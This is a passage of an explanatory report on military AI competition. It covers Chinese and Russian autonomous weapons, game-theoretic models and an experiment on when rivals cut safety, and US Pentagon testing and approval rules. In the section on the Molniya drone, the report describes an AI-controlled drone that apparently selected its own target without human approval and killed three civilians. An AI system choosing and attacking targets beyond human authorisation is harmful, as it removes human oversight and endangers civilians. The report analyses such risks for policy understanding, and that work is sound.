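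Distrust of officers can also make machines more attractive. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA sees decision software partly as a way to compensate for a weak officer corps, and the same software could let a headquarters direct many weapons. But Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised habits may get in the way of using AI advice, and notes that it still depends on foreign chips for the most demanding AI. Machines that allow tighter control from Beijing would suit the party better than machines that decide for themselves at the front, though this is an inference and no Chinese leader has said so explicitly.

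The 59 articles are limited evidence. They are several years old, their authors may not have known about secret programmes, and Bresnick does not claim that they influence policy. Censorship probably removed some criticism, which makes the remaining criticism more striking. But experts can also have motives for pessimism. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry association wrote that the country's sensors lagged behind foreign ones, then recommended that the government fund companies developing sensor technology. American defence companies make similar arguments.

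### What Russia has said and what Ukraine has found

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told students at the start of the Russian school year that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should monopolise the technology and that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader. Writers on military AI have quoted the first remark ever since, usually without the rest. The offer to share may have been insincere, but a talk to students is weak evidence of what the Russian armed forces intended to build.

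In 2014, Russian military planners set a goal of making 30% of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025, according to The Indian Express. Progress was poor at first. When Russia tested an armed unmanned ground vehicle in Syria in 2018, the vehicle lost its signal and missed its targets.

The war in Ukraine gave Russia a practical reason to try autonomy again, because both sides jam the radio links and satellite navigation that drones rely on. Russia has also followed Ukraine in creating a separate military branch for unmanned systems, though people still pilot many of the drones such a branch would fly. Two US officials told The New York Times anonymously that Russia was building Lancet drones that could circle and pick targets on their own. Outsiders cannot check what those officials have seen, but wreckage is easier to examine.

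Between May and July 2026, Russian forces tested AI-equipped Molniya attack drones around the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July, one exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) relays the findings of The New York Times, which spoke to Ukrainian officials and to specialists who had examined the wreckage. The drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer for robots and cameras. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the Russians had not encrypted the computer, so investigators could read its object-recognition code.

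Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) calls the Molniya fully autonomous in its title, but the reported details leave this uncertain. According to Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești*, the Russian operators had designated only "the area or the general objective", and the drone then found a specific target, most likely the propane tanks. The Molniya was an autonomous weapon if the operators designated only an area and the software selected the petrol station. If they chose the station themselves, the software may only have decided which part of it to strike, which is closer to terminal guidance.

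The investigators concluded that the computer alone decided to attack, according to *У російських дронах і ракеті виявили модулі Nvidia*, a Ukrainian news report from Головне в Україні. The code supports part of that conclusion, because it shows that somebody trained the software to recognise petrol stations, among other things. It is harder to tell from a wreck what an operator saw or approved before the crash. Ukrainian intelligence officers showed reporters two damaged guidance systems, but the specialists who examined them were Ukrainian, and Ukraine wants tighter controls on the chips, so it has an interest in the outcome. This is still far better evidence than a parade or an anonymous briefing, and it makes it likely that Russia has at least tested autonomous target selection in combat.

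The same Nvidia module has turned up in other Russian weapons, including a version of the Shahed long-range drone and the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence considers autonomous. The V2U also carries a two-way link over mobile networks, so an operator might be able to intervene where there is coverage. Ukraine's military intelligence says it also found a module in the new S-71M cruise missile. No one has independently confirmed this, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Nvidia Jetson Orin v raketě S-71 Monochrom i ruských dronech*. Even if the claim is right, the module may provide only terminal guidance.

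The Nvidia modules show how much Russia relies on imported electronics. It has no domestic source of comparable computers, according to volny.centrum.cz, and Nvidia says it does not sell them there. But the cheapest versions cost $249, and Nvidia says it cannot trace resales. The board in one drone was marked "Made in China", and how it reached Russia is unknown. Sanctions have probably made these parts more expensive and their supply less reliable, but have not kept them out of Russian weapons. A few thousand computers small enough to fit in a drone are much easier to smuggle than the hardware for a data centre.

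### Whether authoritarian states accept more risk

China and Russia will plausibly be less careful with autonomous weapons than the United States. Leaders who do not answer to a free press, independent courts or competitive elections face fewer consequences when a weapon kills the wrong people. Subordinates who fear punishment may hide a failed test. As one piece of evidence, Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones.

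But submarines are an imperfect guide to drones, and differences in funding and maintenance could explain much of that gap. Scharre also argues that all militaries tolerate accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32% of all deaths in the US forces. The Chinese articles are also evidence against the argument. Bresnick compared his findings with American claims that China has few qualms about military AI, and concluded that the Chinese writers' doubts were largely in line with the Pentagon's.

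Official assurances from any side should count for little. China's 2017 plan promises "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, and a Chinese embassy spokesman told The New York Times that his government favoured a prudent and responsible attitude, while Hegseth told American forces to "accelerate like hell". These remarks are not good evidence that China is more careful. In 2024 China and the United States made a nonbinding pledge to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons in human hands, but it does not cover drones, and Russia has made no such commitment.

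The Zaporizhzhia strike may not show that Russia tolerates unreliable weapons, though it seems to be the best evidence for that charge. Russia apparently tested an experimental targeting system on an inhabited city, but it is unclear whether the drone malfunctioned. If Russian engineers trained it to find petrol stations and it blew one up, it worked as intended. The strike would then be evidence that Russia will attack civilian sites, and will do so without a person approving the final target.

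The war may also explain more than the form of government. Russia is fighting a large war under heavy jamming, and the United States is not. Ukraine faces the same jamming and has also given some of its drones autonomous capabilities. It has suspended national elections under martial law, but it held competitive ones before the 2022 invasion and still has a far freer press than Russia. A fair test would therefore compare Russia with Ukraine before comparing it with the United States. If Ukraine kept a person's approval in conditions where Russia dropped it, that would support the claim about authoritarian states, but if both dropped it, the pressure of war would be the better explanation. China is even harder to judge because it has not fought a war that would show how much risk it would accept.

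Showing that one side is less careful would require comparing similar weapons doing similar jobs. Useful evidence would include how many trials each weapon went through before its military fielded it, what error rate the military accepted, and whether commanders grounded the weapon after a failure, but militaries rarely publish any of this. It would also help to know what each drone does when it loses the link to its operator, because a cautious designer would make it break off the attack and a less cautious one would let it continue. The software determines this, and Ukrainian investigators already have readable Russian code. If they let an independent laboratory run it, outsiders could learn how at least one Russian drone behaves without an operator. A comparison would still need the equivalent code from Chinese and American drones.

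## Models and an experiment on when rivals cut safety

Nobody can yet compare how carefully the American, Chinese and Russian militaries test their drones, but researchers have studied in the abstract when having a rival makes a competitor less careful. Here, cutting safety means fielding a system with less testing, fewer safeguards or less human control than its makers would choose without a rival. Most of this research uses mathematical models of companies or states racing to build very powerful AI, not drones. The models can show which assumptions lead competitors to cut safety, but not that real governments fit those assumptions, and there has been little experimental work to help.

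### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work extends. In the model, *n* teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down.

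The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the loser's enmity toward the winner. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams then all face the same decision and choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*.

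- The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. A win is worth *s* on average and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The expected gain is *εse*/*µ*.
- The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases have a probability of 1/*n*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*.

A team will keep cutting as long as the gain exceeds the cost. It stops when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

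*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, each team's safety level is *µ*/(*en*) at the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams (*n* = 2), *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, safety is one half and the risk of disaster is 50%.

Halving the enmity would double the safety level, up to the maximum of 1, because a team that is less bothered by losing has less to gain from a risky win. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is then less likely to be the winner whose project fails, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. With five teams instead of two, the risk rises from 50% to 80%.

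A large *µ* makes the race safer because capability then affects a team's score more than skipping precautions does. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if *µ* is 1, but by only a tenth of that gap if *µ* is 10.

### Why information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn about capabilities. These are the disaster risks for two teams when *µ* = 1:

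| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

When a team knows only its own capability, *x*, its equilibrium safety level is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity. For two teams with an enmity of 1, this is *x*/2. Weak teams cut safety the most because they are unlikely to win and so have little to lose by making a win riskier. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the risk is 67%.

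Strong teams take more precautions than weak ones, but not enough to make up for this, because the difference in precautions brings everyone's scores closer together. Scores now run from 0 to one half instead of covering a range of 1, so a team that cuts safety slightly overtakes twice as many possible rivals. Even the strongest possible team therefore chooses a safety level of one half, the same as if it knew nothing.

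When every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap, *Δ*, between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Doing so would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore tries to overtake if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety no higher than that to stay ahead. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If the enmity is only 0.5, any lead of at least 0.5 allows full precautions.

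Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information makes a race more dangerous, and call this an "information hazard". Their figures support only a narrower claim, that complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. No government is completely ignorant of its own capabilities, so the realistic choice is between keeping them secret and revealing them. At an enmity of 0.5, revealing them lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

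Secrecy is safer if capability matters a great deal and the rivals are very hostile. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 4, the risk is about 8% if capabilities are private and 23% if they are public. Under secrecy, the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak, but when capabilities are public it can do so whenever the teams are close in capability, which happens more often.

A government might also learn that its rival is far behind and decide it has no need to hurry. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

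### Luck, and the loser's own tests

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states developing a dangerous military technology. In its model, "decisiveness" is how much a small lead matters. A state that leads by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50. If decisiveness is infinite, luck plays no part and the model gives the same results as the 2013 one.

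States generally cut safety more as decisiveness increases, because a small sacrifice of safety then raises their chance of victory more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, revealing capabilities makes the race more dangerous than keeping them private if decisiveness is above about 6, and safer if it is below. The case for secrecy therefore depends on decisiveness, which nobody has measured for any real weapon and which Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to quantify.

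Four historical cases illustrate the model, but they fit it unevenly. The space race fits reasonably well. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried a delayed satellite programme that it had not treated as urgent. The missile race of the same years fits less well. Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the size of the Soviet arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. The model predicts that rivals who discover a wide gap will compete less, yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. The case also concerns how many missiles each side built, and provides little evidence of how carefully it tested them.

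For weapons, a more useful addition is to count the losing side's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's, but a state that is behind in a weapons race still tests and fields weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues let both states' precautions affect the risk, and found that each state then takes fewer. In the earlier example of two equally ignorant sides with an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 1, counting both sides' precautions equally raises the risk from 50% to 75%. Part of the danger from a state's haste now arises when its rival wins, and a state that considers defeat as bad as disaster does not care about the danger in those cases.

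### When a laggard gambles

The state that is behind may also have more reason to take risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. They found that if the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close to the leader, the laggard will neglect safety to gamble for an advantage. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

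A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that the laggard will lose if it waits, and that using an untested system carries a 30% risk of a shared disaster. With an enmity of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.1 to the laggard, so the untested system is the better choice if its chance of victory is above about 5%. A distant laggard with a 2% chance would wait. With an enmity of 0.2, waiting is worth 0.8, and the laggard would wait even if the untested system were certain to bring victory barring a disaster.

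Stafford and colleagues find that helping a hostile laggard catch up can reduce the shared risk, because the laggard no longer needs to gamble. In the public version of the 2013 model, by contrast, the risk is greatest when the sides are level, which is an argument for a wide lead. A government that cites race theory as a reason to stay far ahead is therefore relying on the assumptions of the 2013 model.

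Stafford and colleagues also warn about risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more chances. In the same simplified example, a state with an enmity of 0.2 and an 80% chance of winning if it deploys will hold back while the risk of disaster is 30%. If engineers halve that risk, deploying becomes worth about 0.82 to the state, slightly more than the 0.8 it gets from waiting, so it deploys, and the actual risk rises from zero to 15%. Stafford and colleagues expect this effect when states are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. For weapons, this suggests that better target recognition could reduce the errors in each attack but increase total errors, if militaries then let the software attack where they had previously required a person's approval.

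### Whether restraint spreads

If one side becomes more careful, its rival may do the same or try to overtake it. The 2013 model points to the second response, at least when capabilities are public, because a leader that takes more precautions than its lead allows gives the second team a reason to take risks. Models published in 2026 give different results.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The more companies there are, the larger the share of resources each puts into speed. With enough competitors, they keep racing even when they would expect to lose by reaching AGI, since a disaster would hurt them whether they took part or not. But if one company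 can credibly commit to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, according to UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the model. Earlier sections showed how hard it would be for a military to make such a commitment credible by proving that a person still approves its drones' attacks.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, looked at two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, an estimate based on surveys of experts. Unlike the 2013 model, theirs allows catastrophe to be much worse than losing. Depending on how bad each state thinks it would be, and on how far apart the states are, there are four possible situations:

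- Both states pause because catastrophe frightens them more than defeat.
- Both race because defeat frightens them more.
- Each would pause if it trusted the other to do so, which is the Stag Hunt that Jervis used to describe the security dilemma.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

Officials have the last situation in mind when they say that restraint would let a rival win. In this model it is possible but far from inevitable, and mutual restraint becomes easier as the advantage of winning shrinks. Roussel and colleagues have not yet had the paper peer reviewed, and two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their conclusion suits that campaign, though readers can check the model's logic themselves.

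Restraint may also depend on each side seeing what the other is doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to approach a rising safety threshold, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep a slower pace. This differs from the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, probably because these firms choose repeatedly. In a race with only one decision, a team uses information mainly to judge how much it needs to gamble, but over many rounds information can also reassure each side that the other is still holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses the same set-up and finds that faster progress on safety favours restraint but never rules out both firms racing.

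### An experiment with 338 players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on people. They recruited volunteers online, paired them up and told each one to play a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each round after that. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

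Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk times the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. If the maximum was 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. Different groups played with maximums of 10%, 60% and 90%.

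Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had publicly registered two main hypotheses. One was that players would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The other was that people's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. The data supported neither. Players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted, and the unsafe share in that group was 64%. (A figure caption in the paper gives the direction of this difference the wrong way round.)

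The prize may help to explain why the 60% and 90% groups looked so similar. Suppose both players choose safe development for nine rounds. They tie, and each earns 9 units plus half the prize, or 59. If one of them plays unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and, after allowing for the risk of a setback, can expect about 99 units at the 90% level and about 103 at the 60% level. An occasional unsafe move was therefore a good bet in both groups, even for a player who was not reckless.

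Fernández Domingos and Han then explored the data for patterns they had not predicted. Such patterns can suggest new hypotheses but are more likely than predicted ones to be coincidences. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals, and were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. In the fullest model, the coefficient for this effect is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8. That would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 65%.

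That estimate depends on the type of regression. In the type that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of what looks like a response to the last move may therefore be a pattern the pair settled into earlier. They caution that their estimates are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

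The evidence that falling behind made players less safe is weaker, although the paper's title is based on it. In the fullest model, players who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development if both sides had just played safe, but this result is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant without an adjustment for each player's first move. In a simpler version of the model, players who were ahead instead appear slightly more likely to play unsafe. These results change too much with the method to justify the word "drives" in the title.

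Even if trailing players did take more risks, fear of losing may not be the reason. The losing player could not suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could earn more from unsafe development in every remaining round at no risk. A state that fields an unreliable weapon can suffer a setback even when it is behind.

More experiments would help, but AI models are not yet a reliable substitute for human players, let alone for governments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same race. The models did not share a strategy, some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game, and changing how the game was presented, without changing its rules, could change their moves.

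### How well this fits weapons

Most of the models assume that the race ends when one competitor wins, but few weapons races work like that. Several states already field armed drones, and when one state introduces a new kind, others usually copy it before long. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most new drones are, so extra effort may reliably produce a better drone. But if the lead is temporary, being second does less harm than the models assume, and states have less reason to take risks. The exception is a war in which a few months' advantage could decide the outcome.

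War can also raise enmity above the range the model allows. Armstrong and colleagues limit *e* to 1, at which a rival's victory is exactly as bad as the disaster. That limit is reasonable if the disaster is the end of civilisation, but a government fighting for survival may consider defeat many times worse than a drone hitting the wrong building. If their formula held beyond its intended range, an enmity of 3 would reduce safety in the two-team example from one half to one sixth. This supports the suspicion that the pressure of war, and not only the type of government, explains why Russia and Ukraine have both given drones more autonomy. It also implies that two great powers at peace, each with other ways to defend itself, should feel much less pressure to cut safety than they would in wartime.

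The damage from a bad weapon also falls differently from the damage in these models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a catastrophe that hurts everyone equally does little to slow a race, because each side would suffer it whoever caused it. An unreliable drone harms its owner first, by missing its targets or attacking its own side. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a similar argument about biological weapons, which states have seldom used, perhaps because they are likely to infect the user. Military self-interest should therefore produce more testing than the models predict. (Malfunctions that escalate a crisis are an exception, since both sides would suffer.)

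But an army's self-interest protects only some people. An army harms itself if its software mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, but if the software mistakes a civilian van for a military truck, the victims are civilians and the army may lose only a drone. A state under pressure could test thoroughly whether its weapon hits its target but hardly test whether it chooses the right targets. None of these models separates the two kinds of safety, so none can predict which a hurried state would give up first.

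The experiment is closer to decisions about weapons in one respect, because its players risked their own earnings. They still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. But they were individuals who could earn at most £5 in bonuses and took up to two minutes over each decision. A defence ministry decides over months, and the officials who approve a weapon, the companies that sell it and the soldiers who depend on it have different things to lose. A state could therefore be more cautious than a volunteer if the soldiers have a say, or less cautious if the official who approves the weapon will have left the job before it fails.

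The players also saw their rival's choice after every round. Governments seldom see a rival's testing or its orders about human approval so clearly. If states do copy each other's unsafe moves, as the players seemed to, they will copy what they believe their rivals have done, and a government could drop a safeguard to match a step its rival never took.

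## How haste reaches testing and human control

The V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Its developers planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, a hazard in which a rotor descends into its own disturbed air and loses lift, but carried out only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 a V-22 entered this state and crashed, killing 19 service members. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre takes the test figures from a government audit and reports that the programme manager said "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing every possible test.

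The missing tests might not have prevented the V-22 crash. The programme skipped two thirds of its tests because of a funding deadline, not pressure from a rival, so skipped tests are not by themselves a sign of an arms race. But the case is unusually well documented. The public knows how many tests the developers planned, how many they did, why they stopped, and that the same hazard later killed people. Public records on autonomous weapons are much sparser, and most are American because the United States publishes more of its rules and audits than China or Russia.

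### From an order to a weapon in the field

A leader's order to hurry can shorten any of the steps between an idea for a weapon and its use.

| Step | What it settles | How a hurried programme can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the weapon must do, and how often it may be wrong | Leave the acceptable error rate unstated |
| Data | What the software learns to recognise | Train it on whatever pictures are to hand |
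| Test and evaluation | Whether it works in realistic conditions | Run fewer trials, or easier ones |
| Legal review | Whether forces can use it lawfully | Set a short deadline, or reuse an old review |
| Approval | Whether senior officials accept the remaining risk | Waive it, or approve provisionally |
| Training | Whether crews know the weapon's limits | Send it out before crews have practised |
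| Updates | Whether changed software still works | Install the change without repeating the tests |

Some shortcuts in testing do little harm. If the Army has tested a drone thoroughly, the Navy may lose nothing by accepting the results. Running fewer trials is riskier because more errors can go undetected.

Suppose that a drone built to hunt tanks must not attack civilian lorries, and that it attacks none of the 103 lorries its makers show it in testing. If its true error rate is *q*, its chance of passing every trial is (1 − *q*)^103. That chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 2.9%, so the makers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. After only 33 trials without an error, they could be equally confident only that the rate is below about 8.7%. Among 1,000 lorries, these upper limits correspond to about 29 and 87 wrongful attacks.

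Even a longer test shows only how a weapon performs in conditions like those of the trials. A drone that behaved well in summer fields may do worse in snow, and after a substantial change to its software, the old results are a poor guide to how the new version will behave.

### The rules on paper

The Pentagon's main rules for these weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires that the people who use a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no formal definition. Just Security reports that in 2016 American diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

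The directive is more specific about testing, requiring realistic trials that allow for an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A jammed drone may therefore still attack, but only within those limits.

Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must agree before fielding. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes need the review too, even if the programme promises to leave the autonomous mode switched off. A weapon needs a new review if its software, targets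 or expected surroundings change enough to fall outside the original approval.

CSIS called the review in the 2012 version of the directive "incredibly rigorous", but some weapons are exempt. These include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, which would cover Phalanx. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the current version for still allowing certain waivers. Outsiders cannot tell how often officials use these waivers. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

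### The January 2026 memo

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 puts speed ahead of caution. He writes that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He does not define alignment, but AI researchers use the word to mean that a system does what its makers intend. If Hegseth meant the same, he was accepting the risk that some systems would not. He refers to adversaries without naming a country, and he says that commercial innovation by American companies is fuelling the race.

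Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers", and his list includes "test and evaluation and certification". This could mean that he wants to remove obstacles to testing, which would be welcome, or that he regards testing as an obstacle. The second meaning is more likely because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

To deal with these blockers, Hegseth told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly. The board can waive requirements that the department set itself and that are not in law. Directive 3000.09 is one of these, but Hegseth's memo neither mentions nor exempts it, so it is unclear whether the board could waive the directive's senior review. Michael also has a say in that review and oversees developmental testing, so he is responsible both for removing requirements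 and for judging whether weapons meet some of them.

The memo proves that the board can waive requirements, but not that it has done so. It is not established which requirements, if any, the board has waived, or whether they include tests of any autonomous weapon.

Hegseth's strategy also changes what officials get credit for. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office must rank many of its AI projects by speed and impact, and under Directive 3000.09 the same office issues guidance on testing AI in weapons. One of the strategy's leading projects is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A realistic series of trials would take more than a few hours, though the slogan may refer only to the first design.

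Hegseth also wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. If proper tests of a new model took two months, the Pentagon would have to either shorten the tests or miss the deadline. The rule seems aimed mainly at general-purpose models that staff use for analysis and planning, and it may have little effect on the small recognition programs inside drones.

Since 8 September 2026, a stricter rule on updates has required a person to review and approve any AI-written change to software functions that affect safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule should catch some bad code, but a program without coding errors can still misidentify a lorry as a tank.

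### Fewer people to check the work

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation leads an independent office that tests weapons so that the people buying them are not their only judges. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees standards for realistic trials and evaluates whether the autonomous weapons in its charge have met them. In May 2025, more than seven months before the AI memo, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. His stated aim was to remove redundant work and save money.

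The staff cut reduces the Pentagon's capacity to check weapons, but staff numbers do not show which tests suffered. The testing office might examine fewer weapons, examine each less thoroughly, or take longer. It approves test plans only for major programmes and others that officials have placed under its oversight, so it may never review a cheap drone, however many people work there.

Another staff shortage affects the Pentagon's guidelines on "responsible AI". In 2023 the division that helps to teach them received permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts and was unlikely to fill the rest, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog.

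The GAO questioned officials working on ten AI weapons and tools. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it entered use. So there are gaps at both the first step, setting requirements, and the last, monitoring the system in use. Six of the officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, which may be a good sign because it means those teams had looked for risks.

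Ten projects out of more than 300 cannot show how common these gaps are. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. The answers also do not show whether haste caused the gaps, since a division can be short of staff simply because its superiors do not care about its work.

### Faster approval for weapons against drones

The clearest written orders to shorten particular steps concern weapons that stop drones. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to get these weapons to troops sooner. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its main changes. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests suggest the risk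 is low or manageable, officials are to give interim approval and finish the longer paperwork afterwards.

The memo also makes requests harder to reject. An official who rejects one must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, in a version dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". This version also drops a line under which a deputy general counsel would have helped to coordinate reviews before fielding. The Pentagon has kept the legal reviews, but once completed they now reach its top lawyers through the legal adviser of the task force, which was set up to deliver these weapons.

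The changes may still be sensible. A base with hostile drones overhead is in danger while it waits for paperwork, and repeating the same safety review wastes time. The department's release, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, also states that the memo does not authorise breaking the law or compromising safety. Ten days may be plenty for a simple jammer but too short for a gun that picks its own targets near an airport.

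A surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases prompted this hurry. Some people feared foreign spying, but the orders were a response to the spread of cheap drones, not a copy of any Chinese or Russian shortcut.

### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems rigorously and to draw up standard test methods. He claimed in the memorandum, without giving evidence, that America's competitors use AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

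A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, including friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict American forces' use of its bases or airspace. He asked what the Pentagon would do to prevent such incidents if the new rules shortened testing.

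Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon had asked to update the directive in 2022, was less concerned. He trusted the military to put reliability first, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have finished one without releasing it. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to the rules, but officials may no longer be using it.

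A Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS. The Barrier Removal Board could not then waive those protocols, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements.

### "Completely autonomous systems"

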